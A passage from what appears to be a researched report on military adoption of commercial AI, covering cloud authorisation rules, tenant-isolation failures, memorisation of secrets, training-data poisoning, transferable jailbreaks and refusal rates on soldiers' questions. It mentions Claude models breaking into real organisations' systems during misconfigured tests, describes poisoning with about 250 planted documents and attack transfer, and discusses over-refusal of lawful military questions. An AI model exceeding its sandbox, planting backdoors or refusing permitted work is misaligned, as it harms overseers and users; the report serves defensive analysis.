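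The staff rule covers only people who can access the military system. An engineer who helped train the public model but never touches the military copy appears to fall outside it, even though that engineer's work helped shape the weights the copy uses.

### What an authorisation tests

The military scheme builds on a civilian one. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services for the whole US government, so each agency doesn't have to do a full assessment of its own. It has several sets of security requirements, including Moderate and High. A service that meets either set is acceptable at level 2 without separate written approval from DISA. Level 4 starts from Moderate or High and adds military requirements, while levels 5 and 6 start from High and add more.

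An accredited outside firm does most of the testing. It reviews documents, scans for known flaws and runs penetration tests, which are staged attacks, according to Knox Systems, which sells a pre-approved platform to software companies. DISA reviews the firm's report and can grant a provisional authorisation. With some exceptions, a Defense Department procurement rule, *239.7602-1 General*, allows contracts only with providers that have this authorisation at the right level. Before the service can handle real work, an official on the customer's side must also accept the remaining risk. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) covers the customer's own security duties. Scans continue every month and assessments every year. At level 6 the department may also run its own penetration tests, as the assessment firm Schellman notes.

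An authorisation belongs to a particular service, not to a company or data centre. If one company's software runs on a second company's machines in a third company's building, the rules apply to all three, and the company with the contract is responsible for the others. This arrangement suits AI because the developer and the cloud provider are often different firms. An AI application on an approved cloud inherits part of that cloud's compliance but still needs its own assessment.

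Reusing another agency's assessment saves work, but DISA warns that a civilian agency may have accepted risks that the military shouldn't, and tells its reviewers to check for this. On some points, reviewers still depend heavily on what the provider tells them. When the NSA evaluates a key service, it prefers to test the system directly, but it will accept the provider's statements where testing isn't feasible.

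DISA's guide also tells reviewers to consider how far the management systems connect to the provider's corporate network or its general commercial cloud, but it sets no specific standard for those connections. This is a serious omission because someone who controls the management systems may be able to get around the separation between tenants. The Microsoft case shows how much reviewers can miss, since top Pentagon officials said they hadn't known about the digital escorts until reporters described them.

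The rules pay less attention to reliability than to secrecy. DISA checks reliability only against the FedRAMP standard and leaves customers to negotiate anything stronger in their contracts. A provider could satisfy every rule on separation and still have an outage that stops military and civilian services at the same time.

### How the rules apply to AI

The January 2025 guide has no section on AI models, so its general rules on cloud services and data apply instead. These rules cover some parts of an AI service well.

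A model endpoint is the network address where other software sends its questions. If a company offers the model as a cloud service, the endpoint is part of that service and must be authorised for the level of data in those questions. The approval of another version of ChatGPT doesn't make a public ChatGPT account suitable for level 5 data.

The department owns whatever its users put into a cloud service or create there, unless the contract provides otherwise. This should include stored prompts and probably the model's answers. The provider can't mine this data or use it for any purpose outside the contract, so it can't train a public model on military prompts unless a contract permits it.

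Logs are harder to classify. DISA lets providers own their usage records and monitoring data about malicious activity. If an AI company's misuse filter saves a suspicious prompt, the record is monitoring data, but it also contains the user's words. The ban on unauthorised use should still protect those words, although DISA doesn't address this case.

Caches raise a similar difficulty. An AI service may cache part of its work on a long document to answer the next question faster. If the cache is saved to disk, the encryption rules apply. If it stays in memory, the main protection is the separation between tenants. Separation from the public is physical at level 5 but only logical at level 4.

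Fine-tuned weights are the biggest gap. If a provider fine-tunes a model on military manuals, the department owns the manuals, but the provider made the new weights, and DISA leaves the ownership of such material to the contract. Cleaning up a spill would also be difficult. If a secret document got into the training examples, destroying the document's encryption key wouldn't remove what the model had learned from it. The customer would have to find and destroy every copy of the weights as well. DISA's instructions on spills mention backups and mirrored storage but not trained models.

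The original public weights get even less attention. An impact level applies to the copy in the military cloud but not to an identical copy in a commercial cloud, where it may be easier to steal.

Newer guidance fills in little of this. A July 2025 memo ordered officials to make sure the department's IT was secure against supply-chain attacks and to review cloud providers' defences against disloyal insiders, according to GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*. That could lead to checks on where a model came from, if officials treat weights as part of the IT they buy. A July 2026 memo does mention AI, according to Edwards (2026) in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, but it sets standards for the organisations that defend the department's networks, not for the companies that supply its models. The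 most direct attempt is an industry document, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), which gives auditors procedures for checking clouds that host AI, but a provider doesn't need to pass such an audit to win military work.

### A comparison with Australia

Under Australia's government scheme, assessors examine a cloud provider's own security first, and then each of its cloud services separately (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2020). Agencies can share the resulting report and make their own decisions. The scheme covers government cloud use in general, not specifically the armed forces, so it isn't a direct equivalent of levels 5 and 6. But the review of the provider might be more likely to catch a problem such as Microsoft's escorts, which arose from how the company organised its staff rather than from a flaw in one product.

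The Australians also acknowledge that no assessment can remove a customer's need to trust the provider to some degree. The aim is to gather enough evidence to justify that trust. In separate guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) explains that customers lose some control and oversight because the provider chooses the technology and the operating procedures.

DISA describes ordinary cloud services in the same way, but its rules also allow the department to pay a contractor to build a copy of a commercial cloud on military premises and run it for the department alone. The military customer then chooses the technology and procedures, and would presumably have to decide when to install each new version of the software and of any AI model running on it.

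## How has separation between cloud customers failed?

Since 2023, investigators, researchers and reporters have documented several ways the separation that cloud providers promise can fail. Only one of the cases in the table, the 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service, led to a known theft of customers' data. The others are weaknesses with no known victims.

| Case | What customers shared | Known harm | How long it lasted | Could it affect a dedicated government region? |
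|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online intrusion, 2023 | Microsoft's login keys | Spies read mail at 22 organisations | At least six weeks | Probably not from the public cloud |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Microsoft's login service | None detected | Unknown before the report, three days after it | Perhaps between tenants inside the region |
| Digital escorts, 2025 | Maintenance engineers | None known | Nearly ten years | Yes, the engineers worked on government systems |
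| Shared prompt caches, 2024 | Stored work on earlier prompts | None known | Unknown | Perhaps between users inside the region |
| Nvidia container flaw, 2025 | Software that connects programs to AI chips | None known | Two months from report to fix | Yes, if the region ran the same software |
| Graphics memory flaws, 2025–26 | A graphics card | None outside laboratories | Continuing on affected cards | Yes, if the region uses those cards |

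### A consumer key that opened government mail

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token, a piece of data that the rest of the service accepts as proof of identity. The provider signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can make tokens in other people's names.

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, linked the hackers to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Victims included the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of the House Armed Services Committee. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

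Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it should have been useless against a government department. The company planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process caused a major outage. Its business email service should also have rejected any token signed with a consumer key, but a flaw let those tokens through, so the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

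This is the clearest public example of a weakness in a consumer service causing harm in a government one. The State Department was paying for one of Microsoft's government licences, but the licence did not keep the hackers out. A government licence can be just a better package on shared infrastructure, without the separation of a dedicated region.

The licence did help the department detect the break-in. It included a log of mailbox access that Microsoft didn't give to customers on cheaper plans, and the department's security staff had built their own alert from it. They noticed something odd on 15 June and the next day told Microsoft, which had missed the intrusion. The Commerce Department, which didn't have that licence, learned of its own break-in from Microsoft a week later. It couldn't fully reconstruct what had happened because Microsoft hadn't collected the detailed records for Commerce's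 accounts.

Warning the victims also went badly. Some people took Microsoft's messages for spam and ignored them, so the FBI contacted the account owners itself.

Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June and had corrected the flaw and replaced other keys by 3 July. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of the theft, that the key had leaked in a file recording a system crash, but it soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file. Microsoft didn't correct the explanation for six months, while customers relied on it to judge whether the service was safe again. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

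The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found stronger protection at other large providers. Google, for example, records many of its login tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching record. Amazon gives each customer's users separate keys, which limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. The case is therefore stronger evidence of flaws in how Microsoft had built its login system than of flaws in cloud services in general.

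### A flaw in the login service

Two years later, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found another serious weakness in Microsoft's login layer, this time in Entra ID, the service that organisations use to manage their staff's accounts. *One Token to rule them all* explains that an attacker could have acted as any user in almost any organisation's tenant, including the administrators who control everyone else's access. The attacker could then have reached mail, documents and rented cloud machines. An attacker who only read a tenant's user list and settings would have left no record in that tenant, and no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack.

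Mollema tested the flaw only on authorised tenants and reported it on 14 July 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later, added further protection in August and listed the flaw publicly in September as CVE-2025-55241. The company found no sign of abuse in its internal records, which is somewhat reassuring, but customers can't check this themselves because the logs they would need were never created.

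Microsoft told customers in its public notice that they didn't need to do anything. This was accurate, since the repair was entirely on Microsoft's side, but SecurityWeek argued that the notice disguised the scale of the danger. A customer who read only the notice could easily have thought the flaw was routine.

Mollema couldn't test Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate installations for particular governments. They sign tokens with their own keys, so an attacker in the public cloud probably couldn't have entered one. Separate keys should also have kept out the hackers who used a consumer key in 2023. However, Mollema speculates that the 2025 flaw would probably have worked between tenants inside the same national cloud. If so, each agency would have been exposed to every other tenant in its cloud, including any contractor with an account there.

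Separate keys offer less protection when hackers steal the provider's code. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers had entered its corporate email. Two months later, it said they had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems. The US government says the group is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Government clouds can run much the same code as commercial ones, so a flaw that hackers find in the stolen code may exist in both.

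### Engineers in China

Microsoft kept the Defense Department's sensitive data in a government cloud but didn't keep a separate team of engineers to maintain that cloud. Engineers in China had worked on systems at impact levels 4 and 5 for nearly a decade, ProPublica reported in July 2025. They couldn't log in themselves, so they sent commands to Microsoft's "digital escorts", who had security clearances, supervised the engineers, and entered the commands for them.

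The use of escorts began as a way to save money. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, said defence officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He called escorts "the path of least resistance" and considered the alternative a nonstarter because the extra labour would have made the cloud too expensive for the government.

Many escorts didn't understand the commands they were entering. One contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told the reporters. Federal guidance on maintenance work calls for technically qualified escorts, but it was written with visitors to a government office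 in mind, where an escort can at least see what someone is doing.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests for work. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Matthew Erickson, a former engineer who also worked on it, thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, but he accepted that an escort wouldn't recognise a harmful program with an innocent name. Logs can help investigators later only if somebody who understands the commands reads them.

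Nobody has shown publicly that any of the engineers attacked a government system, but this is weak reassurance because the people watching them often couldn't have recognised an attack.

Microsoft responded within days, saying it had stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. His department then adopted a narrower ban, on staff from adversary countries.

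In August the department sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether the engineers had compromised national security, according to ProPublica. Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan it had given the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention China or foreign engineers, so the department's reviewers could hardly have assessed the risk.

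Of these cases, the escort case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a dedicated government region, because people in China still had influence over what ran there even though the region's separate hardware and logins worked as intended.

### Caches that several customers share

AI services can also leak information through the software that answers requests. A service that caches its work on a prompt can answer faster when a new prompt begins with the same text. When customers share this cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

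Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They looked for differences in response times too large to be chance and detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At two of the seven, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models in the audit shared caches only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies had stated in their documentation.

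The leak could confirm a guess about what someone had sent, but the researchers couldn't use it to recover an unknown prompt in practice. They warned that recovering a prompt might be easier when people fill in a known template, because most of the text is then predictable. Armed forces use many standard report formats, so the warning may matter more for them than for the average customer.

The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the affected model.

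A government region would presumably have its own cache, which the public couldn't reach. People who share that cache could still learn about text their colleagues have sent. Gu and colleagues consider this a slight risk for a company, where the chief executive may send text that other employees shouldn't know about. But in the Defense Department, many people work on things that their coworkers have no right to see. The department could remove the risk by giving each user a separate cache. The researchers expect that this would keep much of the speed gained from caching, since different people rarely send long passages that begin with the same words.

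### Sharing graphics processors

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, which keep the programs apart but let them share one operating system. A container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine.

In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw in the Nvidia software that connects containers to GPUs. Wiz warned in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious customer could take over a whole machine, then steal or alter the data and AI models of every other customer using it. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Wiz reported it to Nvidia on 17 May. Nvidia published a security bulletin on 15 July and advised customers to update.

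Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same software the year before. Its researchers had also shown that weaknesses of this kind exposed sensitive customer data at two hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. These were demonstrations, and Wiz described no criminal use of the 2025 flaw. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Nvidia confirmed the flaw in its bulletin.

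A government region that ran the affected software would have had the same flaw. Wiz notes that a machine didn't have to be reachable from the internet to be at risk. An air gap therefore wouldn't have removed the risk, and it would probably have delayed the update. The rules for level 5 would have helped by keeping the public off the hardware, so a hostile customer would have needed an account in the government cloud. Wiz advises providers to assume that containers will fail and to add a stronger barrier, such as virtual machines.

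Researchers at the University of Toronto have found that in some GPU memory chips, intensive use of certain cells can change the data in neighbouring cells, even when those belong to someone else. Software updates can't fully fix this. *GPUHammer* (2025) used the effect to make AI models less accurate, and *GPUBreach* (2026) used it to take control of an entire computer.

According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, an attacker on a shared machine could steal encryption keys from GPU memory. The attacker could also reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to roughly zero, with almost no change in speed. For a military user, the damaged model could be worse than a stolen key, because staff might go on trusting a model that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

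*GPUBreach* assumed that the card's error correction was off, and Nvidia had advised customers to turn it on. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found, in *GPUThor*, a much stronger form of the effect on four models of Nvidia workstation card and showed that error correction doesn't reliably stop it. They told Nvidia in April 2026, and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia issued a security notice in August, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that no patch existed and that a complete fix would need new hardware. The researchers advise providers not to let customers who don't trust each other share a card.

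These are laboratory results, and they may not apply to the most important AI systems. The largest models usually run on server GPUs with a different type of memory, in which the researchers found no such errors. However, The Next Web also cites a report that attackers might still be able to take over a machine with an A100, a widely used server card. *GPUHammer* notes that Nvidia offers other protection on some cards, including ways to divide the memory between users and to reserve whole GPUs for one customer.

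A government region that uses the affected cards has the same faulty memory as any other region that uses them. Restricting the region to federal customers makes it less likely that an attacker will share the hardware, but an attack can also start from inside the region. The University of Toronto researchers warn that an AI model downloaded from the internet could let an attacker in, even on a machine with a single user.

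Isolation can also fail when someone misconfigures it, as happened in four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in September 2026. Its Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

### Would agencies do better on their own?

Separate buildings and servers would have prevented few of these failures, because they mostly involved things providers still shared, usually for practical reasons. Microsoft, for example, had published its consumer and business login keys through one service because customers asked for it, but hadn't properly updated the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds apart. Some customers also give up protection for practical reasons, such as by leaving a GPU's error correction off because it can slow the GPU by up to 10% and use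 6% of its memory, according to *GPUBreach*.

Passing an assessment doesn't rule out such sharing. Microsoft received the civilian government's approval to handle highly sensitive data in June 2016, around the time it began using digital escorts.

Agencies would not necessarily be safer running their own systems. In the mid-2010s, hackers whom investigators linked to China broke into government-run systems and stole records on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for security clearances. ProPublica describes the theft as the largest breach of US government data up to that time. It affected far more people than the 2023 email intrusion.

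Large providers can also repair a fault for everyone at once. Microsoft fixed Entra ID worldwide three days after Mollema's report. If each organisation had run its own copy, some would probably have taken months to install the update. A small agency would also find it hard to build the controls that the Cyber Safety Review Board found at Google and Amazon.

On the other hand, the State Department's own staff caught the 2023 intrusion after Microsoft had missed it. A fair comparison of government systems and commercial clouds would need break-in rates for similar data on each, and no such figures seem to be public. Large providers may well have fewer failures than agencies would, but each failure can expose many more customers. A hostile state that found a flaw like the one in Entra ID might save it for a crisis, when access to thousands of organisations at once would be most valuable.

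## What can pass between military and civilian users through the model itself?

Even if a provider repaired every fault described so far, so that its military and civilian services shared no login keys, engineers or memory chips, the two services could still run copies of the same weights. Both copies would contain whatever the developer's training put into the original, and anyone who trained one of them further might add something that later leaked.

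### Military secrets in the weights

Fine-tuning a model on sensitive documents makes the weights sensitive too, because models memorise some of the text they train on. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models given the opening of a passage from their training data would continue it word for word. One model with 6 billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and all the models were more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in the data.

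Repetition matters for military versions because fine-tuning often runs through a small set of documents several times. Prompting with a longer opening from a document also produced more exact matches, so a spy who already has half of a secret report would have a better chance of extracting the rest.

A model can hold memorised text without showing it in normal use. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 distinct passages of ChatGPT's training data, including some people's contact details, with about $200 of requests. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to answer like an assistant, so it rarely recited such passages to ordinary users, but they were still in the weights.

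*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that a language model can store at most about 3.6 bits of information per weight. If that held for a model with 10 billion weights, its capacity would be about 4.5 gigabytes. That is far less than its training text, so the model couldn't memorise most of that text, but it is much more than a shelf of military manuals would take up. The estimate comes from small models and is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much of a fine-tuning set a model would actually keep.

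Removing a secret from a trained model is difficult. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) cites research in which an attempt to make a model forget one record allowed an attacker to reconstruct that record. The research dealt with simple models, so the result may not apply to large ones. Still, a cautious agency would treat fine-tuned weights as at least as secret as the most secret document used to fine-tune them.

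### Looking things up instead of training

An agency can avoid this problem by letting the model look up secret documents, much as Gemini for Government does with unclassified ones, and by deleting the questions and answers when each session ends.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how a lookup system preserves the "need to know" rule, under which intelligence staff see only the secrets their work requires. An analyst who covers Iraq gets a library of documents about Iraq. If she asks about spies in China, the model can't answer, because neither her library nor the model's training data contains anything classified on the subject. A model trained on every agency file might answer her. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," said Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for these libraries. He has a product to sell, but his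 reasoning is sound, because model weights can't check a user's permissions the way a library can before it releases a document.

Nevertheless, the Defense Department has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relies on a defence official's comments to MIT Technology Review. Until those discussions, the department's generative models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. Earlier training agreements covered only older image-recognition models and data that anyone could buy.

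Under the plan, staff would bring a copy of a model together with the secret data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only rarely, and only with a security clearance. The department would first test how well models perform after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

These measures should make it hard for secrets to reach the company or the public. They do less to protect secrets within the government, because everyone who can use the finished model can try to extract what it has memorised. The department could train a separate model for each group of people with the same permissions, but that would multiply the cost. It would also remove some of the benefit, because a model trained on everything might find a connection between reports that no single analyst is allowed to read all of.

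### What it would take for secrets to reach a public model

Training a sealed copy of a model doesn't change the public one. For a military secret to reach an ordinary user, somebody would have to put it into the training data of a public model or release weights that already contained it. The model would also have to memorise it, and a user would have to extract it.

| Route | What would have to happen | What stands in the way |
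|---|---|---|
| Military conversations | The developer trains a public model on prompts or answers from the military service. | Company promises and the department's rules on data |
| Test questions and briefings | The developer uses unclassified material from its military contracts to improve a public model. | Apparently little, in the contract terms that are public |
| Fine-tuned weights | Someone steals the weights, or the developer builds a public model from them. | Closed networks and controls on moving files |
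| Personal accounts | An employee pastes military text into a consumer chatbot whose terms allow training. | Workplace rules and the employee's caution |

Companies make their firmest promises about conversations. Oliverio (2026) reported that OpenAI repeated its promise about GenAI.mil data when ChatGPT Mil launched in August. The promise covers only public and commercial models, so OpenAI could still train a model for government customers on the same data. That would be reasonable if the government agreed, but it would raise the need-to-know problem again. Outsiders also cannot check whether a company keeps such a promise, short of finding military text in a public model.

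Military knowledge could also reach civilian users less directly, through the test questions and briefings in the contracts that The Intercept obtained. A company could learn from them that its model is bad at, say, planning supply convoys, and then improve the public model with civilian examples. A hostile army with a consumer account would then get a better planner, even though no secret text had passed into the public model.

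Personal accounts are probably the most likely route for sensitive text to leak. Khlaaf and colleagues quote Craig Martell, then the department's AI chief, who warned that typing something into a public AI tool was "analogous to a public release of that information". Staff have a reason to ignore such warnings when the official tools are worse. The official who told Vincent about working much faster with Claude at home did not suggest that this involved government data, but other people with the same tools and a deadline may be less careful. Better military versions would reduce this temptation, a security argument for sharing models that critics of sharing tend to overlook.

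### Planted flaws in public training data

Material passes much more easily from the civilian side to the military one, because armed forces deliberately adopt public models. Developers train those models on more web text than anyone could read. A hostile group can try to poison a model by publishing documents online, hoping that a developer will train on them and that the model will learn a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.

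Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data. That would give large models some protection, since developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

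About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce nonsense when a certain phrase appeared in a prompt. The models otherwise worked normally. When Souly and colleagues planted documents in the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples and much less on their share of the total.

The experiment has limits that matter for military use. Leading commercial models are probably far larger than 13 billion weights, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the pattern continues at that size. Producing nonsense is also a simple behaviour that a user would notice. An attacker might prefer a model that gave slightly wrong advice about one kind of ship, and planting that behaviour could take many more documents. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would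 have to get them past a developer's filters without knowing which pages the developer would collect.

Even so, the result is worrying because even a small group, let alone an intelligence service, could produce a few hundred web pages. If the attack worked, every copy of the weights would have the flaw, including any copy behind an air gap. Years of civilian use might not expose the flaw if its trigger occurred only in military work. There seems to be no public case of this, but a military customer would struggle to rule out such a flaw without seeing the developer's training data.

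People who work on a model can plant flaws in it too. Khlaaf and colleagues note that developers rely on large numbers of workers to prepare training examples and rate a model's answers, and that a dishonest or careless worker could damage the model. The Defense Department's background checks would not cover most of these workers.

Fine-tuning on military data would add some documents from a more controlled source, but intelligence files include intercepted messages, foreign news reports and captured papers, some of which an enemy may have written to mislead. Human analysts learn to distrust such material. If the department trains models on its intelligence archives, it will need to check for planted examples as well as for secrets.

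### Rehearsing on the public model

An opponent can use a consumer account to look for existing weaknesses that a military copy of the model probably shares, instead of planting new ones. The opponent can't type into the sealed military copy but may be able to influence what it reads. Gemini for Government, for example, takes in web pages through Google Search.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well attacks carry over from one model to another. The researchers found text that made open-weight models ignore their safety training, then tried it on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. It worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. They suspected it worked so well on GPT-3.5 because one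 of their open models had been trained on ChatGPT conversations. The percentages are out of date because developers have changed their models a great deal since 2023. But if training one model on another's output helps attacks carry over, identical weights should help much more.

Khlaaf and colleagues go further and argue that it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing models. Given the low figure for Claude 2, this seems too strong, at least for any single attack. A military version can have filters, instructions and documents that an outsider can't see. An attack that works on a consumer chatbot might therefore fail on the military one, though it would still narrow the attacker's search for one that works. Fine-tuning could remove some weaknesses and add others, since it can weaken safety training.

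Using several models offers some protection. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He worried that the model might fall behind its rivals, but using several also means that a flaw in one developer's weights needn't affect all of the department's work. The protection is incomplete because developers collect much of the same public text, so the same planted documents could end up in several models.

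### Should armed forces build their own models?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that planted flaws and shared weaknesses may make it necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. They are mainly concerned with AI used for intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets. In their view, policymakers had spent too long on the risk that AI would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armed forces were already using AI to decide whom to bomb.

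Much of Khlaaf and colleagues' case rests on traceability, the practice of documenting every step in making a system. Military engineers need this to show that nobody has tampered with equipment that lives depend on. The developer of a commercial model can't trace billions of web pages and the judgements of thousands of workers in the same way. They also cite Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and didn't recommend them for operations.

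Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models link data that companies collected for advertising to lists of people to kill. The models train on information about ordinary people, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers, and the same information can help an army find and follow someone. Any government with access to the models could use this link, so Americans' data could help an enemy of the United States. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to keep personal data out of training sets, and they want limits on the sale of such data to cover models trained on it.

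The danger they describe is real, but their examples don't show that it comes from what models memorise. They discuss Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to help select targets in Gaza, and acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model. In another example, someone connected smart glasses to a facial recognition service that found web pages about strangers, then used a language model to work out their names and jobs from those pages. A model with no personal data in its weights could have done the same. Removing personal data from training sets would keep a model from reciting people's details, but an army that has files on them can still give those files to the model.

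One objection to insulation is that separate military models would be weaker. To keep up, a government would have to pay to develop a leading model again every few months. Michael believes that soldiers are at a disadvantage if their model falls behind. This is a good objection to replacing general-purpose assistants, but a weaker one for narrow tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that a smaller model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one.

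Another reply is that separate models would be tested less. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and independent researchers look for its faults and report them, as Nasr and Zou and their colleagues did. A secret model would have far fewer users and hardly any outside critics, so a weakness that the public would find quickly might go unnoticed for years. But public testing is better at finding common faults than hidden ones, and civilians don't test how a model ranks targets. Secrecy would also make it harder for an enemy to practise attacks on the model. Public use probably makes a model more reliable at ordinary work but does little to show that it is safe for combat.

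The more serious difficulty is the source of a military model's training data. If the Defense Department trained a model from scratch on the public web, it would own the weights but still risk collecting the same 250 documents. To avoid this, it would have to check everything in the training set, which is practical for a narrow model but hardly practical for one that must write well and answer questions on any subject.

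Khlaaf and colleagues accept that military-only models would still make mistakes and that people could still extract training data from the models' answers. They recommend that governments assess whether such models can be built without commercial sources and whether they would be more accurate. Their argument is much stronger for software that chooses targets, the kind of system that worries them most, than for a chatbot that fills in travel forms. Targeting software can be narrow enough for engineers to trace its data, and a planted flaw in it could kill people.

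## Does safety training survive adaptation for military use?

For now, armed forces mostly adapt public models instead of training their own. A well-adapted model would answer a bomb disposal officer's questions about explosives, still refuse to help someone defraud a pensioner, and stay as honest as before on every other subject.

Adaptation can fail in three ways. The model may keep refusing lawful military questions. It may stop refusing requests it was still meant to refuse. Or it may behave worse in other ways, such as by deceiving its users. A test for one of these failures can easily miss the others.

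### How often do public models refuse soldiers?

The most detailed public figures come from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They put 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask and that a model would probably refuse. Another AI model then helped sort the replies into answers, refusals and deflections (vague replies or changes of subject).

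| Public model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Most of the remaining replies were deflections or blanks. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly but 83.3% when it reasoned first, so a single refusal rate for a model can be misleading.

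The Intercept reported that the Defense Department wanted models with "minimal refusal rates", and OpenAI's high figures may help explain why. Emil Michael said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude, so their version of ChatGPT probably refuses less than the public GPT 5.2, unless they ask easier questions.

FitzGerald and the other researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI to the military and so benefits if public models look unsuitable for soldiers. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes a product that the company trained on military tasks with help from former operators. EdgeRunner keeps the 221 questions private, though US military staff and civil servants can ask to audit them. Refusals were less common on a set of 1,500 AI-written variations, at 80.5% for GPT 5.2 and 29.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

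In *ARMOR 2025*, by contrast, a university team (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and the models hardly ever refused. The team had reviewed the questions to keep out violence, which left less to trigger the models' safety training. Ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to be one cause of the few refusals that did occur.

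Both results are believable. A soldier who asks a public model about the rules of war will usually get an answer, but often won't get one about weapons or terrorist tactics.

On the multiple-choice test, the best models averaged 95.4% correct and the weakest 81.1%, and even strong models did worse on questions about the treatment of detainees. Wrong answers were much more common than refusals. An army that judged a model only by how rarely it refused could end up with one that readily gives bad legal advice.

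### What does ordinary fine-tuning do to refusals?

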